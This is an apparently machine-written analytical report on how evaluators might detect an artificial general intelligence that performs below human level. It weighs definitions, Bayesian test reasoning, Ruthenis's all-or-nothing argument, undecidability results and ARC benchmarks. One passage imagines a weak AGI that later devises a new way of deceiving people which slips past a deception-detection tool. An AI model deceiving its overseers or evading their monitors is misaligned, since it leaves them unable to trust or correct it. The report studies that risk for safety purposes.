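# Recognising artificial general intelligence below human level, and the risk of missing it

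## What it means to be general but below human level

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and solve problems across essentially any domain, whereas a narrow system can only do a specific task, such as playing chess or recognising faces. A system could be general and still perform worse than most people because it has little computing power, a poor memory or little practice. Researchers disagree about how well a system must perform to count as AGI, and many assume it must at least match people. Testers might mistake a general system that performs below this level for an ordinary product, and its developer might keep enlarging it.

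Two imaginary systems show the difference between generality and skill. The slow learner can learn anything a person can, including bookkeeping, Portuguese, and a card game invented yesterday. But it needs ten times as many lessons as a person, forgets half of them, and ends up doing bookkeeping badly. A developer trained the other system, the drilled one, on thousands of kinds of task. It drafts contracts and corrects computer code better than most professionals, but it can't learn the new card game, even with lessons. Employers would have good reason to pick the drilled system, and it would outscore the slow learner on almost any examination made up of familiar tasks. Yet the slow learner is the general one, and it may lack only a better memory and more computing power.

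*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by over 100 experts, describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged". The leading systems answered expert questions in mathematics and science but still had trouble counting the objects in an image. Such a record could belong to a system drilled on particular tasks, with gaps in what it can do, or to a general system with weak spots.

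### Breadth and level

The slow learner has more breadth (the range of things a system can do or learn to do), and the drilled system has a higher level (how well it does them). A system can be high on one scale and low on the other. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), the science journalist George Musser describes pocket calculators as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, as barely articulate but general.

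*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by performance and generality. A general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including ones such as learning new skills. Its level is the standard of performance it meets or exceeds on most of those tasks.

| Level | Minimum performance on most tasks | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
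|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | an unskilled person, or slightly better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | the median skilled adult | Siri, Google Assistant | none |
| 3, Expert | the top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
| 4, Virtuoso | the top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
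| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

The scheme's lowest level of general AI is Emerging, which the paper defines as "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human". The paper put the chatbots of 2023 at this level because they wrote short essays and simple code competently but did much worse at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy.

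This comes close to describing the slow learner, but it leaves out a system that could learn in every domain and still performed worse than an unskilled person. The table has no place for such a system because the only entry below Emerging in its general column is human pieceworkers. How much this omission matters depends on the task. An unskilled person scores about zero at translating Latin, so even a bad learner can match them. But people can follow a conversation or remember yesterday without special training, so a system has to do these things well to match an unskilled person.

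According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI systems that act on their own, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that Morris and colleagues' breadth axis has only two values, narrow and general. They proposed five grades of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how diverse those tasks are. Five grades are surely better than two, but a count of mastered tasks would still rank the drilled system above the slow learner. The two differ in how well they handle unfamiliar tasks.

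An older definition of AGI does not mention human performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes it from a 2007 book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, one of the first with the term in its title. Under this definition, an AGI has some self-understanding and self-control, solves complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learns to solve problems unknown to it when its makers built it. Goertzel still holds this view, and told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

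Most later definitions include a human standard. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI must act with a high degree of autonomy and do most of the work that has economic value better than people can. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AGI, requires a system to combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* uses a lower standard, the level of most human experts on most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer.

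*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten abilities worth ten points each, so a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. The total doesn't show how evenly a system's abilities are developed. A system with half marks in all ten abilities scores 50%, and so does a system with full marks in five and none in the rest.

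Under any of these human-standard definitions a sub-human AGI is impossible by definition. Nobody could overlook one, because none could exist.

The human standard also has problems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because there is no agreed set of tasks, way of adding up abilities, or budget of resources for the comparison. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the party claiming to have built an AGI usually picks the tasks and can add or remove some afterwards. The same paper gives the best defence of the human standard, which is the pragmatic argument that if a system does expert work across a wide range of paid jobs, demanding some further "generality" looks like letting metaphysics obscure an obvious fact.

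That defence is good enough for a customer, but much weaker for someone who has to guess what the next, larger version of the system will do. More computing power might make the drilled system a bit better at what it already does, while the slow learner might improve at everything. Morris and colleagues similarly remark that gaining the ability to learn new skills may speed up a system's progress to the next level.

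A more radical objection is that general intelligence does not exist. The psychologist Alison Gopnik says this in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024). She argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that being better at one can mean being worse at another. Young children, for example, learn flexibly but plan badly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is not general either, so no definition centred on humans can claim generality. These critics are right to question the word "any", since neither people nor AI systems learn everything. But we can still use the range of things a person could learn as a rough measure of breadth, without also using human performance as the measure of level.

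In this report, AGI therefore has the meaning given at the outset, which sets no human standard for performance. A weak AGI has general intelligence but performs at or below human level, like the slow learner. A pre-AGI system may be very capable but lacks general intelligence, like the drilled system. The essay *Four Phases of AGI* calls one of its phases "below-human AGI", and treats the phases as ranges of unequal width with blurry boundaries. It places ChatGPT and similar systems in that phase because they do many things tolerably. That doesn't show that they are weak AGIs in the sense used here, because a drilled system would also do many things tolerably.

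### How developers build and test language models

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. The strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Developers set the weights by training the network rather than writing them by hand. In training, the network predicts the next word in a passage of text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers then train the model further on particular kinds of task, such as following instructions or solving mathematical problems.

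The training score measures only how good the predictions are. A network could lower its error by storing many separate tricks or by forming a more general way of working things out, and the developer would see the same falling number. It is also hard to tell which happened by inspecting the weights. Aguirre thinks researchers are not much better at understanding weights than at discerning thoughts by looking inside a brain.

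Computing power, or compute, matters both during training and during use. More compute during training allows a larger network, more text and more rounds of adjustment. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. During use, compute lets a finished model write out many intermediate steps before it answers, which has brought large gains on hard problems in mathematics, software and science. The same model can therefore perform poorly with little compute and well with a lot, without any change to its weights. This is crucial for the slow learner, because a shortage of compute may be what keeps it below human level.

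Evaluators measure performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, often with the scores of a group of people for comparison. Burnell and colleagues propose a demanding version for AGI. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as learning, memory and reasoning, and would test a system on each with tasks kept secret from developers. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. Each system would get a profile showing what share of the people it beats on each faculty.

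The secrecy matters because a high score may reflect only recall if the training text contained the questions or others much like them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes this complaint about the bar exam and the SAT in a 2024 Scientific American article, saying that they fail to separate a model that regurgitates its training data from one that learns flexibly. Bengio and colleagues describe a further problem, the "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

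Even a perfectly clean benchmark measures level much more directly than breadth. Morris and colleagues say that finding several tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. Burnell and colleagues treat a lag behind humans in any one faculty as proof that a system cannot match human generality. Both rules are sound for the question they answer, but the slow learner and the drilled system both fail them at the human level. Morris and colleagues also want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. This would help, but they leave open which tasks should count and how many a system must pass. There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes in its review of claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached it.

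### Two errors, and how to weigh a test result

An evaluator can judge that a system is not general when it is (a missed detection) or that it is general when it isn't (a false alarm).

A developer that fails to recognise a weak AGI will keep treating it as a capable tool. The developer will add compute and memory, whose shortage may have been limiting the system, and perhaps supervise it less. The mistake might become obvious only once the system performs far above the level at which anyone planned to control it. A false alarm leads a developer or government to hold back a useful product unnecessarily, so patients, researchers and schools wait longer for it. Fewer people will also listen to the next warning.

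Bengio and colleagues call this tension in AI policy in general the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A pause is easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous system, which is a reason to fear missed detection more than false alarms. False alarms still matter, though, because a rule that flagged every capable model would be useless even though it would never miss a weak AGI.

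How far should a test result move an evaluator's opinion? The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the result if the system is general, divided by the probability of the same result if it is not. Bayes' rule then says:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the system is general before the test, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. If the prior odds are 1 to 9 (a 10% chance) and the result has a likelihood ratio of 3, the posterior odds are 1 to 3 (a 25% chance). A result with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds, however impressive it looks. When the alternatives are a weak AGI and a drilled pre-AGI system, a brilliant mark on a familiar exam may even have a ratio below 1, because the drilled system is more likely to earn it. An evaluator also cannot simply multiply the ratios from ten similar tests, because this is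 valid only if, once we know whether the system is general, the result of one test gives no further information about the others.

How high the odds must be to justify caution depends on how much harm each error would do. If missing a general system would do twenty times as much harm as a false alarm, and caution would prevent that harm, then caution is the better choice whenever the odds that the system is general are above 1 to 20. In that case, an evaluator doesn't need to be sure that a system is general, but does need tests with likelihood ratios well away from 1.

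Whether such tests exist depends first on whether there is a point at which a system becomes general, or only a gradual rise in ability. If there is such a point, would a test detect it while the system was still weak? If the tests are slow or uncertain, would adding resources in small steps leave enough time to act on the results?

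## The argument that a weak AGI would look like an ordinary capable system

Thane Ruthenis argued in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (May 2023) that testers might mistake a weak AGI for an ordinary capable system. The essay explains why he expects developers to get only one chance at alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. He reasons that general intelligence is all or nothing, and that the component responsible for it could form while still weak. That internal change would then come before any jump in capability, and a tester who watched only the system's behaviour would see nothing unusual. In the comments, readers disputed almost every step of the argument, and Ruthenis answered many of them.

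### Why general intelligence might be all or nothing

Ruthenis begins with an analogy from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed list of rules. Though simple, it can, as far as anyone knows, carry out every calculation for which a step-by-step procedure exists. A system is Turing-complete if it can do whatever a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. A basic pocket calculator isn't Turing-complete because it can only perform the operations on its buttons. A home computer from the 1980s is Turing-complete, so with enough time and extra memory it could run any program that a supercomputer runs. A system either has this property or lacks it, and one that only just lacks it still can't imitate the systems that have it.

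His other analogy is probability theory. A short list of requirements for consistent reasoning under uncertainty determines the rules of probability, and a reasoner that breaks those rules makes serious mistakes. Ruthenis concludes that some important abilities are all or nothing, and that there may be only one way to have them.

He then argues that human intelligence is an ability of this kind. People can think about any mathematical object. They can also group many parts into a new whole, such as chess moves into a strategy or traders into a market, and learn the different rules that the whole follows. Their memory is limited, but pen and paper extend it. Ruthenis adds that any mind operates in a world too large to fit inside it, so it has to summarise. Since it can't know in advance what the next useful summary will look like, it needs to be able to model anything.

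In the comments, Ruthenis defines general intelligence as a way of planning that can take in and use any newly formed concept, which requires more than Turing-completeness. He gives the example of noughts and crosses. If you had forgotten the game, and someone told you the rules and gave you an hour to think, you could work out that the centre square is a good opening without playing any practice games, even in your head. An animal that finds a strange fruit, he says, has to taste it to learn whether it is good.

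The analogies show that all-or-nothing abilities exist, which is all Ruthenis claims for them, but they don't show that intelligence is such an ability. The premise about people is also open to doubt, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* rejects it by denying that human intelligence is general.

### Is there a line, and has AI already crossed it?

The commenter cfoster0 doubted that there is any such property "left for us to unlock", and asked what Ruthenis would expect to see if it did not exist. Ruthenis answered that he would expect animals' minds to be much more varied. For example, we might see octopuses carry out long sequences of actions that reliably benefited them, without being able to understand why those actions worked. But he said people can always figure out what an animal is doing, and have yet to meet anything in the universe that they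 can't model.

In reply, cfoster0 said that the universe and other animals did look incomprehensible at first. On this view, people came to understand them because language let each generation build on the last, while their basic ability to learn was much like that of other species. Ruthenis said that language and culture would be impossible without the all-or-nothing property. Another reader agreed, arguing that if ordinary animal learning plus language were enough, many more species should have developed at least a primitive culture. Yet another thought the difference came from human hands, which are so well suited to tools that intelligence was more useful to our ancestors than to other animals.

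The octopus argument has a weakness that neither side raised. A process beyond human understanding might look like noise, in which case nobody would record it as a failure of understanding. The octopus case avoids this problem because the animal's success would be visible, but most of the universe has no such success to explain.

The history of AI also counts against Ruthenis. As cfoster0 pointed out, people once thought that logic, strategic games, language and art each required some core of generality, and engineers then found ways to do them piece by piece. This is good evidence that impressive abilities don't require general intelligence, but weaker evidence that general intelligence doesn't exist. It also helps Ruthenis a little, since it means a very capable system could lack general intelligence.

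The same commenter also raised the possibility that the line exists but is so low that AI crossed it long ago. Turing-completeness is a very low bar. Rule 110, for example, is Turing-complete, and it is just a row of cells, each on or off, that change according to their own state and those of their two neighbours. If generality is similar, the small neural networks of 1995 may already have had it, and everything since has only added memory, knowledge and better methods.

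Ruthenis thought that if a simple, general method of solving problems worked even in tiny networks, programmers would have found it by hand last century and would now use it for everything. But, as cfoster0 replied, a method can be simple and general without being efficient. AIXI, a theoretical design for an agent that plans using every computable model of its surroundings, is fully general, but attempts to approximate it haven't led to correspondingly better results. Another reader noted that Ruthenis's definition seemed to cover the training algorithm itself, which can produce solutions to a very wide range of problems.

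If the threshold for AGI is that low, a system has already reached it, the whole field missed it, and nothing dramatic followed. An evaluator would then have little reason to look for that moment and should instead track the quantities that kept growing afterwards.

Another commenter accepted that universality is all or nothing but expected the quantities underlying it, which might include the complexity and generality of a system's learned rules of thumb, to grow continuously. The commenter thought a system would become universal when these quantities passed some level, without any jump in what it could do, and that the language models of 2023 might already have passed it. Ruthenis replied that a universal system can sustain its own progress, using each new concept to form another without further training. The commenter agreed that this would create a feedback loop but said that others already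 exist, such as AI helping researchers to build better AI, and asked why the new one should be much stronger. Ruthenis answered that existing scientific data may contain enough information to settle many open questions, so a system able to think quickly would not have to wait for experiments. He cited AI's success at predicting how proteins fold. That success came from a narrow system, so it shows that existing data can hold undiscovered answers but not that general intelligence is what finds them.

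One reader offered a small mathematical model of how gradual growth can end in a sharp change. Take the sum of a geometric series:

a + ar + ar² + ar³ + … = a / (1 − r), for r between 0 and 1

We can think of r as the average number of further ideas each idea leads to. When r is 0.5 the total is 2a, at 0.8 it is 5a, and at 0.9 it is 10a. At 1 the total has no limit, so there is a real threshold, but the total rises faster and faster as r approaches it, which would give an observer some warning. Ruthenis's argument works only if the curve is different and stays close to its earlier trend until after the threshold.

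### How the component could form without showing

Ruthenis gives several reasons why a newly formed general-intelligence component might have little effect. The component might have very little compute or be rarely used. Learned habits might override it, much as instincts override people's decisions. The system might also lack skill in directing it. He compares this with early humans, who lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains had reached modern size.

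In a footnote, however, he says he expects the component to be "pretty powerful from the start". He assumes a weak start to show that developers would be in trouble even in this more hopeful case. So he thinks a long period of weak AGI is possible but not likely.

The hope is that developers could use such a period to practise on a real AGI, studying it and making mistakes they would survive. One commenter pressed this point by asking why an AGI couldn't also end up at the human level, if humans have general intelligence and can't take over the world. Ruthenis said that people are limited by their brains' computing power and by their inability to rewrite their own instincts, and that training would not naturally stop at the same limits. Developers would continue training, which would give the component more compute and more control over the rest of the model.

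The commenter could not see how today's training methods would let a component rewrite a model's weights. Ruthenis then said that he expected AGI to need some ability to reprogram itself while running, and the commenter suggested that developers might avoid designs with that ability. This suggestion is useful if Ruthenis is right. But the component could gain influence without rewriting anything, because ordinary training strengthens whatever connections reduce the model's errors, and the component might reduce them.

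Ruthenis thinks that developers who had a weak AGI to practise on would still mostly learn about pre-AGI systems, because learned routines would produce nearly all its behaviour. He calls the component's contribution "a rounding error". Suppose researchers build a tool that detects deception by finding the routines the model uses to deceive people. The tool works well because the component is too weak to create new routines. A tool aimed at the component itself would cost a lot and seem to achieve nothing, so a sensible manager would cancel it. Later the component grows stronger and devises a way to deceive that uses none of the known routines, and the first tool misses it.

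The point about what developers have an incentive to study is strong if the component exists as a separate part. The commenter who expected gradual growth denied that the problems would change in kind once systems became general. If so, lessons from earlier systems would carry over. Another reader expected AGI to come from language models with added memory and tools, which would reason in readable, plain language. Such a system would become general slowly, and its developers would get several attempts. That would help only while the written reasoning remained a good guide to what the system was doing.

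Ruthenis also worries that there may be no weak period, because of what he calls an "agency overhang". By agency he means the pursuit of goals across changing circumstances. By 2023, developers had put enormous compute into language models but had hardly trained them to pursue goals, and arguably didn't know how. If these models were not general, he reasoned, their instincts were already far more advanced than any animal's. If someone discovered how to encourage general intelligence even slightly, the first AGI would have much more compute than it needed. It might go from being a weak component to having abilities far beyond human ones within a few steps of a single training run.

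The overhang argument assumes that one missing ingredient is holding back a huge stock of resources. A reader asked why that ingredient should be close if researchers had made no progress on it. Ruthenis compared the situation to a machine with ten necessary parts, of which engineers have built nine. The reader answered that the last part might be much harder than the others, or might be many parts. Since 2023, developers have also built many systems that act on their own, the kind for which *Defining AI Agents* collects criteria. Some of the overhang may already be gone, though Ruthenis could say that these systems still lack the kind of agency he meant.

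The overhang also conflicts with the worry about missed detection. If the weak period lasts only a few training steps, testers will miss the weak AGI because they have almost no time to examine it, and better tests of finished models would not help. Ruthenis can worry about both because he is unsure which will happen, but a developer would need to prepare for them differently.

### The made-up variable

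Ruthenis uses a sum to show why testers might overlook a weak AGI. A user tells a language model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and then asks for 3 plus vulpnftj. The model answers 2. The training text almost certainly never used that string as a variable, so the model has apparently learned something new.

Ruthenis thinks this is a very limited kind of learning. In training, the model may have formed a routine for variables, with one blank for a name and another for a value. It would then only need to put the new name, "vulpnftj", in one blank and −1 in the other, and do the addition.

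He suggests that language models do everything in this way. The routine for variables might sit below one for arithmetic equations, followed by one for equations in general and then one for mathematical reasoning. Each has blanks that the model fills with details from the user's request. Similar families of routines would handle physics, philosophy or literary analysis. If a user asked the model to ponder the meaning of life as Genghis Khan, it would combine what it had stored about Khan and about thirteenth-century thought. With enough routines and enough ways to combine them, such a system could respond sensibly to almost any request without creating a new routine.

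Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is stored knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Ruthenis claimed that language models had a great deal of crystallised intelligence and "zero fluid intelligence".

The sum can't test this claim, because a weak AGI would almost certainly answer 2, and so would a drilled system with a routine for variables. If each gives the right answer 99 times in 100, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the answer doesn't help the evaluator tell them apart.

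Harder questions don't automatically help. A model tested on a newly invented board game might manage it by blending its strategies for two similar games, if it has already learned a hundred others. Ruthenis's main point is that nobody knows how far apart problems are for a model. A game that seems original to its inventor may be very close to something in the training text.

At the other extreme, he says, inventing a new field of science on request would be definitive proof. But a weak AGI would almost always fail this test, as nearly all people would. Suppose, for illustration, that a weak AGI would succeed once in a thousand attempts and a drilled system once in a million. A success would be very strong evidence of AGI, with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A failure, which the evaluator would nearly always see, would have a ratio of about 0.999 and would barely change the odds.

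A good test would have to be harder than the sum and easier than the new science. Ruthenis conceded this in the comments, when he discussed training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it for later discoveries, but he doubted that anyone would know how difficult to make the test. His doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't show that behaviour carries no information. It would be surprising if a model could succeed at twenty very different invented games just by blending material from its training text, when each game was unlike anything its testers could find there. Twenty successes would be some evidence of general intelligence, though weaker than twenty independent results, because the same unknown breadth of training might explain them all.

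The commenter who had asked about humans also asked how Ruthenis knew that other people are generally intelligent. He said he relied mostly on introspection and generalising from himself to others, but also on the argument from Turing-completeness and the lack of anything that people can't model. The commenter put more weight on the fact that people do science. If that is what convinces us, behaviour can reveal general intelligence, at least in principle. Ruthenis can rightly reply that other people have brains like his own, which makes it safer to generalise from him to them than to a language model. But this only means that an evaluator needs more behavioural evidence about a model than about a person.

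Ruthenis supported his claim about fluid intelligence by saying that the models' ideas seemed stale and had led to no scientific breakthroughs. He was judging the models of spring 2023, and his judgement doesn't automatically apply to those of 2026. Even then, one commenter predicted that a good test would find a modest amount of fluid intelligence in the models, and that the amount would rise gradually.

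Later assessments are consistent with both views. Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-5 earned no marks for storing new long-term memories, which could be true of either a fixed collection of routines or a weak AGI with a very bad memory. The 2026 claims about GPT-6 Astra did not settle the matter because, as AGI Society found, there was no accepted test. Ruthenis had made a similar complaint in the comments. He thinks the view that enlarging language models will be enough to produce AGI is false but hard to refute by experiment, since its supporters can always say that another tenfold increase in size will work.

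### Two assumptions that need not go together

The worry about missing a weak AGI depends on two assumptions, that general intelligence is all or nothing and that its early outward signs are weak. Ruthenis argues for both, but neither implies the other.

Turing-completeness shows that an all-or-nothing property can be easy to detect in a weak system. Suppose you have a slow computer with a small memory and an expensive calculator with a thousand built-in functions. The calculator will do better on almost any set of ordinary sums. But if you give both of them a short program that the calculator's makers never thought of, only the computer will be able to run it, though slowly. This test works because the calculator's manual lists its functions, so you know which programs aren't built in. A language model has no such manual. The difficulty of spotting a weak AGI therefore comes from not knowing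 what the model already contains, rather than from the property being all-or-nothing.

Outward signs of generality can also be weak if there is no line and generality rises gradually. If the available tests mostly measure stored skill, evaluators could badly underestimate how general a system had become, and its developer could add resources because of that mistake. The developer would still be surprised by how much the larger system could do, even though there would be no single moment to miss. Rejecting Ruthenis's line is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the problem of detection.

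Missing a weak AGI is more serious if general intelligence forms suddenly and then takes over, because a developer who recognises it slightly late may face a very different system. If it rises gradually, a short delay leads to only a small error. Ruthenis's argument for the worst outcome also requires the general-intelligence component to grow faster than people can test and respond.

One reader compared the essay to a Jenga tower, because removing one claim could bring down the rest. The reader said that an argument with more than ten such claims would probably fail even with 90% confidence in each. The arithmetic is right if the claims are independent, since 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.35. Ruthenis answered that much of his case rests directly on evidence about human thinking, and said that he would collect the relevant psychology papers. The criticism is weaker against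 the worry about detection, which depends on fewer claims, than against his conclusion that developers will get only one chance. Even a 35% chance of a disaster would justify a great deal of caution.

### Whether a perfect test is impossible

Ruthenis thinks better tools for inspecting a model's internals could in principle reveal a weak AGI. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no procedure could always tell whether a program is a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than the brightest people.

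Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to show that no procedure can always determine whether a program will harm people. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Now suppose we had a procedure that could always detect harm. Take any harmless program, and write a new one that first runs the harmless program and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if the old one stops, so we could use the harm detector to determine whether the old program stops, which Turing showed is impossible in general.

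To extend the point to intelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly sort every possible program into the two groups. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". The theorem does not depend on the intelligence being superhuman, so the same reasoning would apply to a weak AGI if generality were a property of what a program computes.

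Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem may not cover intelligence, because the theorem doesn't cover properties that depend on how a program works. One such property is having exactly ten internal states, which we can check by counting them. Speed is another, because two programs can give the same answers while one takes a second and the other a century. Fox thinks speed is part of intelligence, and asks us to imagine a ChatGPT that took a year to reply to each question. Its answers might be impressive, but we would probably think it less intelligent.

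If intelligence requires a certain speed, the proof no longer works. A program that had to finish another calculation before doing anything intelligent might take a million years to begin, which would be too slow to qualify. Fox doesn't claim that a perfect test therefore exists, since some properties that depend on how a program works are also undecidable. Fox proves this for the property of having a given number of states and stopping on every input, and concludes that the question remains open until someone defines intelligence more precisely.

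Rice's theorem may apply to a weak AGI, depending on how AGI is defined. If AGI means being able to learn in any domain, however slowly, then speed doesn't matter and the theorem may apply. If it means having the component that Ruthenis describes, the question is about how the program works, and the theorem alone doesn't settle it.

Either way, these results have little bearing on whether an evaluator can judge a particular model correctly. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every possible program, but it allows procedures that are right about many of them. The theorem also concerns unlimited machines, whereas a finished language model has fixed limits on the length of its inputs and outputs. In principle someone could list every answer it would give, although the list would be far too long to write down. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could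 work with a small rate of error. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, likewise says that their argument does not rule out practical work on the safety of future systems. No theorem rules out a test that weak AGIs pass noticeably more often than drilled systems do, and an evaluator could use such a test as evidence of which kind of system a model is.

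## Tests that compare systems with people on unfamiliar tasks

Because a drilled system does so well on familiar tasks, a test of generality has to use unfamiliar ones. It also has to account for what the system already knew and how much it had practised. Researchers have defined intelligence in ways that account for some of this, and have built tests intended to apply those definitions.

### An average over every possible environment

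Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most sweeping definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They measure how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a stock market. The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ

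Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

Suppose there were only two environments, with unrealistically short programs. The first environment's program is 3 bits long, which gives a weight of 1/8, and the second's is 5 bits long, which gives 1/32. The drilled system scores a perfect 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while the slow learner scores 0.6 in both.

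Drilled system: (1/8 × 1) + (1/32 × 0) = 0.125

Slow learner: (1/8 × 0.6) + (1/32 × 0.6) ≈ 0.094

The drilled system scores higher even though it fails in one of the two environments. To beat it, the slow learner would have to earn more than 0.8 in both. Universal intelligence therefore doesn't separate breadth from level, and a weak AGI could score below a system that specialises in simple environments.

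With equal weights the slow learner would have won, so the ranking depends on the preference for simplicity. Legg and Hutter base this preference on Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the best. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this justification for the weights. The weights also depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another.

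Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and finding K(μ) means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever without our being able to prove it, which is the halting problem again. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", so estimates can get closer to the true value with more computation but never reach it for certain. They conclude that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

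### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published a definition in 2019 that puts learning at the centre. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If we leave out the weights he gives to different tasks and courses of training, his formula is roughly:

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill reached × difficulty of generalisation ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

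Chollet defines the last three terms using the shortest program that could do the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of that program that the system has before it begins. Experience is the useful information that practice offers and the system doesn't yet have. A bad learner misses much of this information and has to receive it again, so its experience can total more than 1. The difficulty of generalisation is the share of the program that you couldn't get from the simplest solution to the practice examples. If that solution also works in the examination, the difficulty is zero.

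Suppose the slow learner and the drilled system both reach full skill at a card game with a difficulty of 0.5. The slow learner begins with prior knowledge of 0.2 and needs experience of 1.8, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25. The drilled system already knows similar games, so it begins with prior knowledge of 0.9, needs experience of only 0.1, and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.5. In a second game, unlike any it knows, the drilled system never reaches the required skill and scores 0, while the slow learner scores 0.25 again. Both average 0.25 over the two games.

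If the test includes more unfamiliar games, the slow learner pulls ahead. But the tester has to know which games are unfamiliar to a system, and nobody can measure the prior knowledge of a model trained on an enormous quantity of text. Chollet's terms also involve the lengths of shortest programs, so, like Υ, they cannot be computed exactly.

Chollet wrote puzzles that need almost no prior knowledge beyond what all people share. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs three generations of these puzzles.

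### Coloured grids

ARC-AGI-1 appeared with Chollet's 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells by 30, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every hollow shape with red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only "core knowledge", such as the ideas that objects hold together and that shapes have an inside and an outside. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format but combines several rules or makes one depend on another. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third generation, people spend an average of about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds on one from the second.

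For years, systems scored poorly on the first set. The winner of a 2020 competition got about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5% with models trained further on each puzzle's examples during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models then made rapid progress by writing out long chains of reasoning before answering. The foundation sees this as the first sign of fluid intelligence in language models, and says that models without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026.

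Progress on the second set was faster. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first set and 90.4% on the second.

The foundation tested over 400 untrained members of the public to check that people could do ARC-AGI-2. Every puzzle is solvable, but not necessarily by most people. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, discusses why only two to five people out of nine found the intended solution.

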